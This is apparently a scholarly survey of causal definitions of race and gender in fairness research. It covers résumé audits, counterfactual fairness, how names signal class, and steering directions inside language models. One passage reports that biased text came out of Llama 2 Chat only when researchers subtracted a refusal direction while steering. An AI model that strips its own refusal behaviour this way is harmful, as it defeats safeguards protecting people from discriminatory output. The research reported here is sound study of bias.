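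An audit needs a second alignment, which keeps only what is on the résumé. Many possible people could have sent a given résumé. Let Race₁ be the most common race among those who could have sent Résumé₁, and Race₂ the most common among those who could have sent Résumé₂. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

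The right-hand side is what Bertrand and Mullainathan measured by changing names. The left-hand side is the effect of race.

Mossé and colleagues also consider whether an experiment might alter the alignment. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from men called Jamal, employers might change their view of who has that name. Mossé and colleagues reply that an alignment can depend on how common various features are, but that researchers running a small experiment can usually ignore the change. Another objection is that being invited to interviews is itself part of a person's racial position. They answer that the employer has not yet decided whether to invite the applicant, so that decision cannot yet be part of the applicant's race.

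This is a good answer to the claim that no causal model can represent race on a thick view, but it depends heavily on causal consistency. Mossé and colleagues initially expect the alignment to be largely consistent because it tracks a real relationship between race and its constituents. However, a real relationship doesn't guarantee consistency. Crimson is a shade of red, for example, but if a bird pecks only at crimson, the effect of making an object red depends on the shade.

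### One change, several ways to make it

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use invented numbers to work through the cholesterol example that Weinberger used. In their first case, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it. In their second, only total cholesterol affects the disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease, first case | Risk of heart disease, second case |
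|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first case, setting total cholesterol to medium produces a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. The average risk in the whole population, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.48, so the same intervention could raise or lower risk. A randomized trial would not expose the problem, because it would produce one number that depended on which drug the researchers had used, and the data would not show that dependence.

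In the second case, both ways of reaching a medium total give a heart disease risk of 0.3, and causal consistency requires this kind of agreement. But Spirtes and Scheines include another disease that depends on HDL alone, and its probability is still 0.9 or 0.2 depending on how the total became medium. By the same reasoning, race could be a good abstraction for explaining callbacks and a bad one for explaining salaries.

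Résumés raise the same problem. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé changes the applicant's most likely race, and so does changing "Harvard" to "Howard". Mossé and colleagues accept that the two changes may affect callbacks differently. A researcher can relax the condition and combine several such effects into one approximate effect of race, but must then decide how much weight to give each effect and how much disagreement to tolerate. Mossé and colleagues regard these as partly moral decisions, which depend on why discrimination is wrong. They say it is an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible alignment is consistent enough across many settings.

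Researchers must also choose which people to compare. When they change the name on a strong résumé from Greg to Jamal, the résumé may go from describing many typical Gregs to describing a few unusual Jamals, or nobody. An auditor may still care about the comparison if she thinks Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same offers as their white classmates. But finding no gap between those groups would not rule out discrimination against other Black applicants.

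Mossé and colleagues use an example from Hu's later work to separate this choice from the choice of alignment. Suppose a man and a woman interview for a job with the same résumé and answers, both wearing skirts and make-up. In a single-level model, holding clothing fixed implies that clothing is not part of gender, which is odd because the norms about skirts are obviously gendered. With an alignment, the researcher can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed to compare women who follow the norms with men who break them. Similarly, gender in *Bostock* could have four values, with conforming and nonconforming versions of man and woman. Firing a man for having a husband would then be a response to his gender.

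Mossé and colleagues give the critics much of what they wanted. Kohler-Hausmann insists that nobody can detect discrimination without first saying what race is and what fairness requires, and Mossé and colleagues write those judgements into the model. They also find a place for the idea that discrimination calls for a constitutive explanation. Suppose Oona's parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or if childhood had different norms. The first question is about moving Oona to a different category, and the second is about changing the category itself. Both are causal questions, and people may mean either when they say that someone suffered because of her race.

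### A class component in a "race" direction

Researchers also use causal abstraction to search for variables inside neural networks. Here it helps with the prior question of what an edit would have to change to count as an edit to race. Suppose again that part of a "race" direction coincides with a direction for income. A researcher could subtract that part before steering the model.

Whether the income component is contamination depends on the alignment. On a thin alignment, income is only a correlate of race, so any change in perceived income would be an off-target effect, and subtracting the component is an improvement. On a thick alignment that includes economic position, subtracting it removes some of race and leaves something closer to solid state race.

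Choosing between the thin and thick alignments can change the main result. Suppose moving an applicant along the income component raises the recommendation rate by six percentage points, moving him along the rest of the direction raises it by one, and the two effects are additive. The effect of "race" is then one point on the thin alignment, which excludes income, and seven on the thick one, which includes it.

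Experiments can still test how well a chosen alignment works. If changing the name, the college and the stated race all shift a model's decisions by similar amounts, a single race variable summarizes them well for that task. Karvonen and Marks found that one direction reduced the gaps for both names and colleges, which is encouraging, but two gaps can shrink together even if the underlying effects differ in size.

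Some of the critics' arguments apply to such an edit better than others. Steering a model on one résumé doesn't change what names mean in society or in the model's training text, so the point about redefining a whole category has little force. Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example is harder to dismiss. By the middle layers, the model's representation of "Howard University" may already depend on the name "Jamal". An edit at that stage could change the race the model assigns to the applicant but leave its representation of his college unchanged. The resulting activation might not match what the model would compute for any applicant, Black or white.

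A researcher who does not want to choose between the alignments can report the whole range of effects, as Spirtes and Scheines suggest for cholesterol. In the imagined case, the researcher would report an effect of one point without the income component and seven points with it.

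## Counterfactual fairness and the changed attribute

A researcher who edits a model's activations to change an applicant's race is posing a counterfactual about that applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) had already formalized this idea for simpler prediction programs. It defines a prediction as fair to a person if the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Much of the later dispute is about what else would change along with a person's group.

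### The definition and its three steps

The definition needs a causal model of how people come to have the features that a school or a bank sees. A is the protected attribute, X is the other observed features, such as grades, and U is a set of background factors that nothing in the model causes. Ŷ is the prediction. In slightly simplified notation, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with features x and attribute a,

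P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the person would get if someone set the attribute to a′ and let the effects spread. The part after the vertical bar is what the researcher knows about the real person, and it is the same on both sides. Her actual grades and actual group are evidence about U, even when the question is about a world in which her group is different. The formula uses probabilities because this evidence may not determine U exactly.

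Suppose Dana applies to a law school with a grade-point average (GPA) of 3.3. She belongs to group 1, whose members have had worse schools, and the modeller believes that this costs them 0.4 points:

GPA = 3.4 − 0.4A + U

Here A is 0 or 1, and U is everything else that affects grades, with an average of zero.

1. Infer the background factors. A member of group 1 with U = 0 would have a GPA of 3.0, so Dana's U is 0.3.
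2. Set the attribute. Change A from 1 to 0 and keep U at 0.3.
3. Recompute. Dana's GPA would have been 3.4 + 0.3 = 3.7.

If the school admits everyone with a GPA of at least 3.5, it rejects Dana but would have admitted her had she been in group 0. The rule is counterfactually unfair, although it never uses anyone's group. A rule that admits everyone whose U is at least 0.2 is counterfactually fair, but the school has to know Dana's group to apply it, because it cannot work out her U from her GPA alone.

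Kusner and colleagues applied the same method to a survey of 21,790 law students. They predicted first-year grades from the parts of each student's GPA and entrance exam score that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables, so meeting this definition of fairness reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Changing the attribute alone

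The school could also run a simpler test that changes Dana's group but leaves her GPA at 3.3. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, call this a *ceteris paribus* change ("all else equal") and give Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé audit as an example. A *mutatis mutandis* change ("changing what needs to be changed") also adjusts the attribute's effects, as in Dana's three steps.

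The 3.5 cutoff passes the first test, which checks whether the school treats equal records equally, but fails the second, which checks whether it passes on an earlier disadvantage. Kusner and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, in which the modeller marks some effects of the attribute as acceptable and leaves them in place. For example, if women freely choose more competitive courses, a university might take that choice as given, though somebody then has to decide how free it was.

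Alvarez and Ruggieri prefer the second kind of change, and build on Kohler-Hausmann's phrase "fairness given the difference". They start from situation testing, a legal technique that compares a complainant with similar people inside and outside her group. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants in a world where being a woman lowers a person's salary and bank balance. One woman had a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, but would have had $50,796 and $13,852 as a man. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have her finances. The new method compares how often the bank rejects women like her with how often it rejects men whose finances are similar to those she would have had as a man. With 50 people in each comparison group, the ordinary test flagged 5 percent of the women as possible victims of discrimination, and the new one flagged 20 percent.

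The simulated bank applied the same rule to everyone, so the extra cases come from the salary gap that the researchers built in. They also counted any excess in women's rejection rate, however small. The result makes sense as a measure of indirect discrimination, the European legal concept they had in mind, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. They add that critics of counterfactuals overlook that a well-specified model changes a person's other features along with her race. This answers the complaint that such models hold everything else fixed, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's complaint that some of those features are part of what race or sex is.

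### Which category and which imagined world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. They think we must answer two questions before we can say whether she would have got in if she had not been Latina.

One is what makes someone Latina. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they argue, the category makes sense for the purpose of fighting injustice and arguably cannot vary apart from that purpose. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. The argument about social construction is too hasty, because in the model that Mossé and colleagues later proposed, race can include a person's social position and a researcher can still vary it.

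The other question is which imagined world to look at. On a standard philosophical account, the relevant worlds are those most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. But a white Nora could have the same street and school as the real one, or a street and school typical for white families, and each version is similar to the real Nora in a different way. A causal model replaces this vague standard with the rule that whatever does not depend on race stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart's best point is to ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race. In Dana's case, for example, the result depends entirely on the modeller's figure of 0.4.

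They also misstate the definition they criticize. They write that everything else about the person must stay the same, and their version of the formula has A = a′ after the bar on the right-hand side. This formula would compare Dana with a different applicant, one from group 0 who also has a 3.3 and therefore has a U of −0.1. Kusner and colleagues discuss this comparison separately and show that it can reveal a gap even when a predictor is counterfactually fair.

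Kusner and colleagues address whether race can be a cause by treating "setting" race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. This resembles Sen and Wasow's view of race as a "bundle of sticks," and neither account settles which changes to include.

Loftus, who helped write the 2017 definition, later worked on an alternative that keeps attributes such as race fixed. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what else would have had to be different for a person to get a job. If an employer hires every majority applicant but only the qualified minority applicants, a minority applicant has fewer ways to get the job, and the method measures that difference in opportunity. It does not need modularity, because no mechanism in the model changes. However,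 it still needs a causal model, and someone has to judge whether "qualifications" partly measure access to resources.

### Who gets into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept causal models of sex but argue that the method often fails. Nearly all such models assume that U is unrelated to the attribute, as if people had been assigned their sex in a randomized trial. For the law school, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have looked just like the women who applied. This would have been false in the 1950s, when most men at college would not have gone if they had been born female.

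Applicants are not a random sample of the people born, even if sex is close to random at birth. Suppose discouragement keeps most of Dana's group from applying, so that U averages 0.3 among group 1 applicants and zero among group 0 applicants. Their average GPAs are then 3.3 and 3.4. An analyst who sees only applicants will estimate the group's disadvantage at 0.1 instead of 0.4, and will therefore put Dana's U at zero and her counterfactual GPA at 3.4 instead of 3.7. Her rejection will look fair because 3.4 is still below the cutoff.

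In some cases the data contradict the assumption. The Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, includes everyone in a US census sample who meets fixed conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. Fawkes and colleagues calculate that if the usual assumption held, her chance of being included could be no higher than about 0.475.

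If the counterfactual changes Dana's group when she applies rather than at birth, the change cannot affect grades she already has, so this is the simpler test that leaves her at 3.3. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings the method guarantees only a statistical balance between groups. They leave race out of their formal analysis because it is far from random at birth, when it is already correlated with family education, class and neighbourhood.

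Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, defends the assumption on moral grounds. Researchers have often mistaken social disadvantage for innate difference, so he thinks it is safest to treat average differences between groups as errors in measurement or modelling. This is sensible for whole populations, but among applicants it disadvantages a group whose weaker members never applied.

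Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point with a severe disability that halves the time a person can study. They argue that anyone who manages to apply to law school with it must be exceptional, yet the method would treat that person as average. Silva, another co-author of the original definition, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). If two candidates have the same score and only one is disabled, the disabled candidate would have scored higher without the disability, and the other would have scored lower with it. A predictor that counts both the actual and the counterfactual score in a candidate's favor will therefore rank the disabled candidate higher. This is correct, and even the misled analyst gives Dana 3.4 instead of 3.3. But the adjustment is much too small, and Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem.

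### Demographic parity

This statistical balance is demographic parity, which means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. It is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because it requires no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. If a predictor uses only the background factor U, and U is unrelated to group, then the predictions are unrelated to group too. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and define U as its output. A new predictor that repeats this U is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group does not change U.

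A simple method, also tested on the law school data, gives each person the score that their rank within their own group would earn in the whole population. It achieved parity with a typical error of 0.921. One of Kusner and colleagues' methods had an error of 0.936, and another had a lower error of 0.908 but failed the parity test.

Silva replies that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's grades. Suppose the school admits the top fifth of each group, which satisfies parity, and Dana is in the top fifth of hers. The policy is counterfactually fair to her only if she would also have been in the top fifth of group 0 had she belonged to it. The equation for her GPA guarantees this, because it gives her the same U in either group. But different abilities might matter in the two groups' schools, and then her rank could change. No data, even from an experiment,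 can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

So the two criteria differ, but they coincide in the simple models that researchers often use. Silva's defence also has the drawback that whether a decision was fair to Dana can depend on an assumption that no evidence could settle. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, when they called such assumptions "in general unfalsifiable".

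### The three steps inside a network

A researcher studying a neural network knows every equation in it. The prompt and the network's fixed parameters determine every activation, so if the output is just the probability of "Yes", there are no hidden background factors to infer. The researcher replaces the chosen part of an activation and runs the remaining layers. The result is exact, and the researcher can see the output both with and without the edit.

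Longer outputs take more care, because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so two texts may differ by chance. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) carry out all three steps: they infer random draws that could have produced the original text, edit the model, and generate the text again with the same draws. A little of Silva's problem remains, because the draws can be represented in several ways that give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

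We can compute a counterfactual exactly and still not know what else should change along with the edited attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 edited with other researchers' method to place the Louvre in Rome. The original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308. In the counterfactual text, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such extra changes as side effects or spurious associations, but a museum in Rome probably would have had a different founder.

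The same issue arises with gender. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that steering GPT-2 from male towards female biographies can also change people's professions, and proposes a way to hold chosen features fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead changes the stated sex or race of fictional people in a model's output and regenerates the rest. It reports moderate total and direct effects of sex on income.

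Suppose a language model reads Dana's application and a researcher edits its representation of her race. The application still lists her GPA as 3.3, though the edit may affect how later layers interpret that number. To produce the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define, the researcher would also have to change the GPA to 3.7, and that 0.4 increase comes from a theory about schools, not from the network. If the model rejects everyone below 3.5, it will reject Dana both before and after the edit, but it will still be counterfactually unfair to her.

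In the 2017 framework, the attribute is a labelled column in a table, and the equations are partly guesswork. A network's equations are known, but none of its numbers is labelled "race". A researcher might move Dana's activation to the average for another group, or replace part of it with the same part of another applicant's activation, at one layer or several. The effect of each edit can be computed exactly, but different edits can give different results. Whether an edit counts as giving Dana a "different race" depends on what the researcher takes race to be, and on whether the edit changes that and little else.

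## What the contrasting examples differ in

A researcher needs a direction to move Dana's activation towards another group, and gets it from a contrast set. The two sides of the set should differ only in race or gender, but a word that indicates someone's group usually indicates other things too, and the direction can include those as well.

### Gendered words, dialect and stated labels

Contrast sets for gender often differ in more than pronouns, even though a researcher could change "he" to "she" throughout an English text and leave the rest alone. Cyberey and colleagues computed their gender direction from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits, so the sentences about women describe different traits from the sentences about men. This was deliberate, but one can't tell from the contrast set alone how far the direction separates women from men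 and how far it separates, say, gentle people from tough ones.

The texts for race differ in dialect. One collection pairs tweets in African American English with human translations into mainstream white English. Another pairs instructions closer to mainstream English with machine translations into African American English. The two collections translate in opposite directions, so using both should cancel some of the difference between original and translated text.

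Differences in formality are harder to cancel. One example in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs "I was finna call you later" with "I was going to call you later", then continues with "hadda" in the first version and "had to" in the second. "Finna" is distinctive of African American English, but many other Americans also say "hadda" in casual speech. A model may also fail to connect a dialect with the intended group. Cyberey and colleagues found many sentences that models associated with a group other than the labeled one.

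Cyberey and colleagues took a second set of texts from *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022), in which each participant wrote one text as themselves and another from the perspective of a different racial group. When a white participant writes as a Black person, the text shows how that participant thinks Black people write. This makes the collection useful for detecting stereotypes, its original purpose, but less suitable for isolating race. The collection also includes the writers' genders, so the researchers could use it to compute another gender direction.

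Stating a person's race outright avoids the guesswork. *EquiSteer* (2026), which describes a method for image generators, combines 15 subjects such as "an old woman" with 14 contexts such as "playing guitar" to make 210 prompts. It contrasts each prompt with a version that adds a stated race. The two prompts therefore differ both in whether they mention race and in which race the image should show. Comparing prompts that state different races would remove the first difference.

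Mentioning race can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In the simulated trials of Cyberey and colleagues, a model built for legal work convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the same model convicted Black defendants 14.7 percentage points less often than white ones. Cyberey and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between dialects and labels explains such reversals. They may also occur because developers train models to avoid open racial bias, and a stated race is probably more likely than a dialect to trigger that training.

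### Names and social class

Names are the most common cue in résumé tests, and the evidence about what they convey besides race or gender is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers inferred social class from the names on the résumés. Later researchers asked people what they associate with such names and found that class mattered in two ways.

The education of the mothers who choose a name affects whether people recognize it as Black. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, chose names from New York birth records. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92 percent of those named Jabari, but only 13 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57 percent of the Jabaris'. Gaddis then asked 7,881 people online what race they associated with various names. Respondents answered "Black" 92 percent of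 the time for the quarter of Black names whose mothers had the least education, and 60 percent of the time for the quarter whose mothers had the most. White names showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. Respondents recognized them as White 64 percent of the time in the least educated quarter and 76 percent in the most educated.

Less educated mothers tend to give the most recognizable Black names, and more educated mothers the most recognizable white names. Dropping names that people don't recognize, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, seems sensible, but it can enlarge the class contrast while making the racial contrast clearer. Surnames can partly solve this problem. Adding a typically Black surname, such as Washington, raised the recognition rate for Black first names from 75 to 82.5 percent, so a researcher could use it with a first name like Jabari.

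People also infer class from names they do recognize. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents thought people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. They rated Hispanic names lower still. In one survey, respondents learned the person's degree and still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The gap was considerably smaller, but still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

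The surveys don't directly contradict Bertrand and Mullainathan, because asking people about class makes them think about it. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that a hiring manager might not think about class unprompted. But the surveys make it more plausible that some employers assume everyone with a Black-sounding name is poorer, which Bertrand and Mullainathan's comparison of names within each race could not rule out. In the survey that asked only about class, the ratings of most Black names did not overlap with those of most white names.

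Crabtree and colleagues say that how researchers should respond to the class signal depends on whether they see it as a "feature" or a "bug". This choice resembles the one between thick and thin theories of race. Those who see it as a bug can pick names that suggest the same class for each racial group, but they must then assume that perceiving someone's race doesn't cause beliefs about their class. Crabtree and colleagues don't recommend giving up names, since photographs and recordings may convey even more information besides race.

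### Directions that contrast answers

Some directions that researchers label "race" come from contrast sets in which nobody's race changes. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed directions for race, gender and six other categories from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a collection of questions that test for stereotypes. In one question, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding and running a red light. The model has to choose who was driving, and the right choice is "Can't answer" because the text doesn't include this information.

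Each category had 300 pairs. Both sides of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the letter of the chosen answer, and one answer is less stereotyped than the other. In a pair made from the question about the car, both sides would mention David Li and Timothy Schneider. The pairs therefore give a bias direction, which separates more stereotyped answers from less stereotyped ones, rather than an attribute direction, which would separate people of different races.

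The race version worked reasonably well for its purpose, raising Mistral 7B's accuracy on race questions from 55.5 to 64.5 percent. In the car example, steering changed the model's answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer". Half of BBQ's questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the direction may partly represent a reluctance to guess. There is no particular reason to expect it to make a model treat a Black applicant as white. Siddique and colleagues suggest that contrasting words such as "he" and "she" might lead to different findings.

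StereoSet, another collection of stereotypes, has the same structure. One item introduces a friend from Norway and offers the stereotyped continuation "It's so cold there" and the anti-stereotyped "They have so many beaches", so the friend is Norwegian in both. *Dialz* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for steering, builds a "race" vector from 500 StereoSet pairs and uses it to reduce stereotyped text. The vector's name could lead readers to mistake it for a representation of people's race.

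In an early experiment, reported in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), Lu and Rimsky turned StereoSet pairs into multiple-choice questions and computed bias directions for gender, race and religion. Without steering, the model refused to complete their prompts about race. They expected adding the race vector to make its answers more biased, but it kept refusing and called the prompt "offensive and discriminatory", even when they made the steering much stronger.

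When Lu and Rimsky steered with the race vector, they got racist text only if they also subtracted a separate direction for refusal. Subtracting the refusal direction alone produced bland sentences about doctors, lawyers and engineers, so the race vector did contribute to the bias. The race vector also made the model's answers about gender and religion more biased. In the chat model, the race and gender vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The two vectors were less similar in the version of Llama 2 without chat training. This suggests that the "race" vector in the chat model represented something like offensive stereotyping in general. Lu and Rimsky think that training the model to refuse offensive requests may have led it to group different kinds of bias together.

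### Text edits as compound treatments

Even when the only difference a reader would notice between two paired examples is someone's race or gender, the wording also differs. Models sometimes give different answers after trivial rewording, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit is a compound treatment, combining a change in the attribute with a change in the words that express it.

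Most tests of this kind rely on an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance. It holds that when a treatment comes in several versions, the version makes no difference to the outcome. Let Y(a, k) be a model's output when the attribute has the value a and the prompt expresses it with the wording k. The assumption is that

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for any two wordings k and k′. For example, a prompt can present a patient as female by using "she" or by including the line "patient gender: female". If the model gives a different diagnosis in each case, "the effect of the patient's gender" has no single value. This is the problem that Spirtes and Scheines found with total cholesterol.

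Researchers can specify the wording more exactly, or show that a result holds across many wordings. Yang and colleagues instead compare each edit with a paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged. The paraphrase has to change about the same share of the text, because rewording more of the text has a larger effect. In one test, harmless paraphrases of 5 percent of the tokens changed 6 percent of a model's answers, and paraphrases of 60 percent changed 14 percent of the answers.

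They first tried this on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. In a model with 8 billion parameters, swapping the gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9 percent would have looked like serious gender bias. In a model with 70 billion parameters, swapping the gender changed 7.4 percent and paraphrasing changed 6.0 percent. That 1.4-point difference was significant, but much smaller than the 7.4 percent a test without paraphrases would have shown.

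Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a study of medical advice that had found models sensitive to both gender and writing style. They used its 100 patient descriptions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. They ran 120 tests, covering each edit with three questions about treatment, five ways of measuring change and two models. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, all of them with colourful language and the smaller model, and none with gender edits.

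An edit has to be compared with a paraphrase as well as with the ordinary randomness of a model's answers. Compared with randomness alone, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a real effect, but in 12 of those 14 the edit changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did. The method could still detect larger effects. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's.

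Yang and colleagues did find gender bias with this method in a different task. They gave two models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40 percent. Few answers changed, because the models were usually very confident. In the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

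The biography results are a reason for some caution about the medical results. An edit and a paraphrase can change the same number of answers even if the paraphrase changes them in all directions and the edit changes them mostly in one. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the change, and they had far more texts than in MedPerturb. They also warn that a paraphrase of a medical case can accidentally change its meaning, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. The medical results undermine the earlier evidence of gender bias in these tasks, but they don't show that there is none.

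### What matched pairs can remove

A contrast set with many matched pairs deals with some of these problems. If the two applications in each pair list the same income, the listed income can't account for the average difference in activations. Accidental differences in wording that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out. But anything that consistently differs between the two sides remains in the average, and adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

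In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested how much of the difference comes from changing a name. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, approved about 27 percent of each group, yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the calculation with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and adding it to the model's activations had much less effect on mortgage decisions.

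This is good evidence that the original difference depends on which group the names come from, but weaker evidence that it represents race rather than class. When a researcher pairs white-sounding names with one another at random, class differences average out. The Black-sounding and white-sounding names, however, may well differ in class. A more demanding placebo would compare names like DaQuan with names like Jabari, whose bearers have nearly the same racial makeup but differ in their mothers' education. If that comparison produced a direction similar to the "race" direction, class would probably be part of both.

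Matching also controls only the text of the examples. If a model interprets the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race, as Kohler-Hausmann argued employers may, the average difference will include those different interpretations.

Combining several kinds of cue, such as names, dialects and stated race, would help rule out differences specific to one of them. Spelling differs between dialects but not between stated races, so a direction that works for both cues probably represents more than spelling. Class is harder to rule out this way because Americans may associate it with all three cues.

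## How a direction is computed and applied

In its simplest form, the attribute direction for one layer, often computed only from the last token of each example, is

d = (average activation in group A) − (average activation in group B)

Dividing d by its length gives u, an arrow of length one that points the same way. For any activation h, the dot product u · h (found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results) is the projection of h onto u, which measures how far h lies along the arrow.

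Nothing in the calculation looks for race. Suppose an activation is a baseline plus a sum of features, where feature k has its own direction vₖ and is present in an example to the degree fₖ. The baseline cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

d = Σₖ (average fₖ in A − average fₖ in B) vₖ

So d contains every feature the model encodes, weighted by how far the two groups differ in it. Features with equal averages drop out.

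He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for the case of a single correlate. Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. The gap between these shares is 0.77. Rewritten for averages, the formula is

d = (weighted tube difference among images with the same diagnosis) + 0.77 × (average difference between the two diagnoses)

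A "chest tube" direction computed from these images is therefore partly a direction for collapsed lungs. The same algebra applies to race and income.

### An example with two coordinates

Imagine a model whose activations have only two coordinates, one for an applicant's group and one for social class. The hiring score is simply the class coordinate. Group A's names suggest a somewhat lower class, so its activations average (1, −0.3), and group B's average (−1, 0.3). Then

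d = (2, −0.6) and u ≈ (0.958, −0.287)

The direction u lies almost entirely along the group coordinate. Adding u to an activation lowers the score by 0.287, and moving an applicant from A's average to B's raises it by 0.6. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the model responds to race, although the score does not depend on the group coordinate.

If the researcher matches the examples on class, the averages differ only in the first coordinate and u becomes (1, 0). Steering along this direction doesn't change the score, so it can't close the 0.6 gap between the groups' average scores, which comes from class. Someone who counts class as part of race may think the matched direction leaves out the part that matters.

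The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.958, but steering with them can still have different effects. The effect depends on both how much of a feature the direction contains and how strongly later layers use that feature, so a small component can produce all of it.

### Weighting by the model's answers

Subtracting averages gives a sentence that barely suggests a gender as much weight as one that makes it obvious. In their 2025 study of gender, Cyberey and colleagues weighted each sentence by the model's own response to it. They asked eight open models to name the gender in a sentence x and computed

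s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

from the probabilities for the next token. Sentences scoring above 0.05 formed a female set, those below −0.05 a male set, and the rest a neutral set with average activation h₀. For the female set they then computed

v_F = Σ s(x)(h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

and did the same for the male set to get v_M. They scaled both to length one, and the gender direction is v_F − v_M. They chose the layer where the sign of the projection best matched the sign of s on new sentences.

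To remove the gender signal, they subtracted from each activation its component along this direction. They measured bias as the root mean square of s, which is zero if a model never leans towards either set of words.

| Model | No edit | Difference in means | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
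| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted method did better in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. But "bias" is a misleading name for the score in the table. The models had to name a gender, and Cyberey and colleagues removed explicitly gendered words from only half of the sentences. For many of the others, a confident answer is correct. The drop from 0.65 to 0.02 shows that the edit stops Mistral NeMo from naming a gender, but the model could still treat women and men differently.

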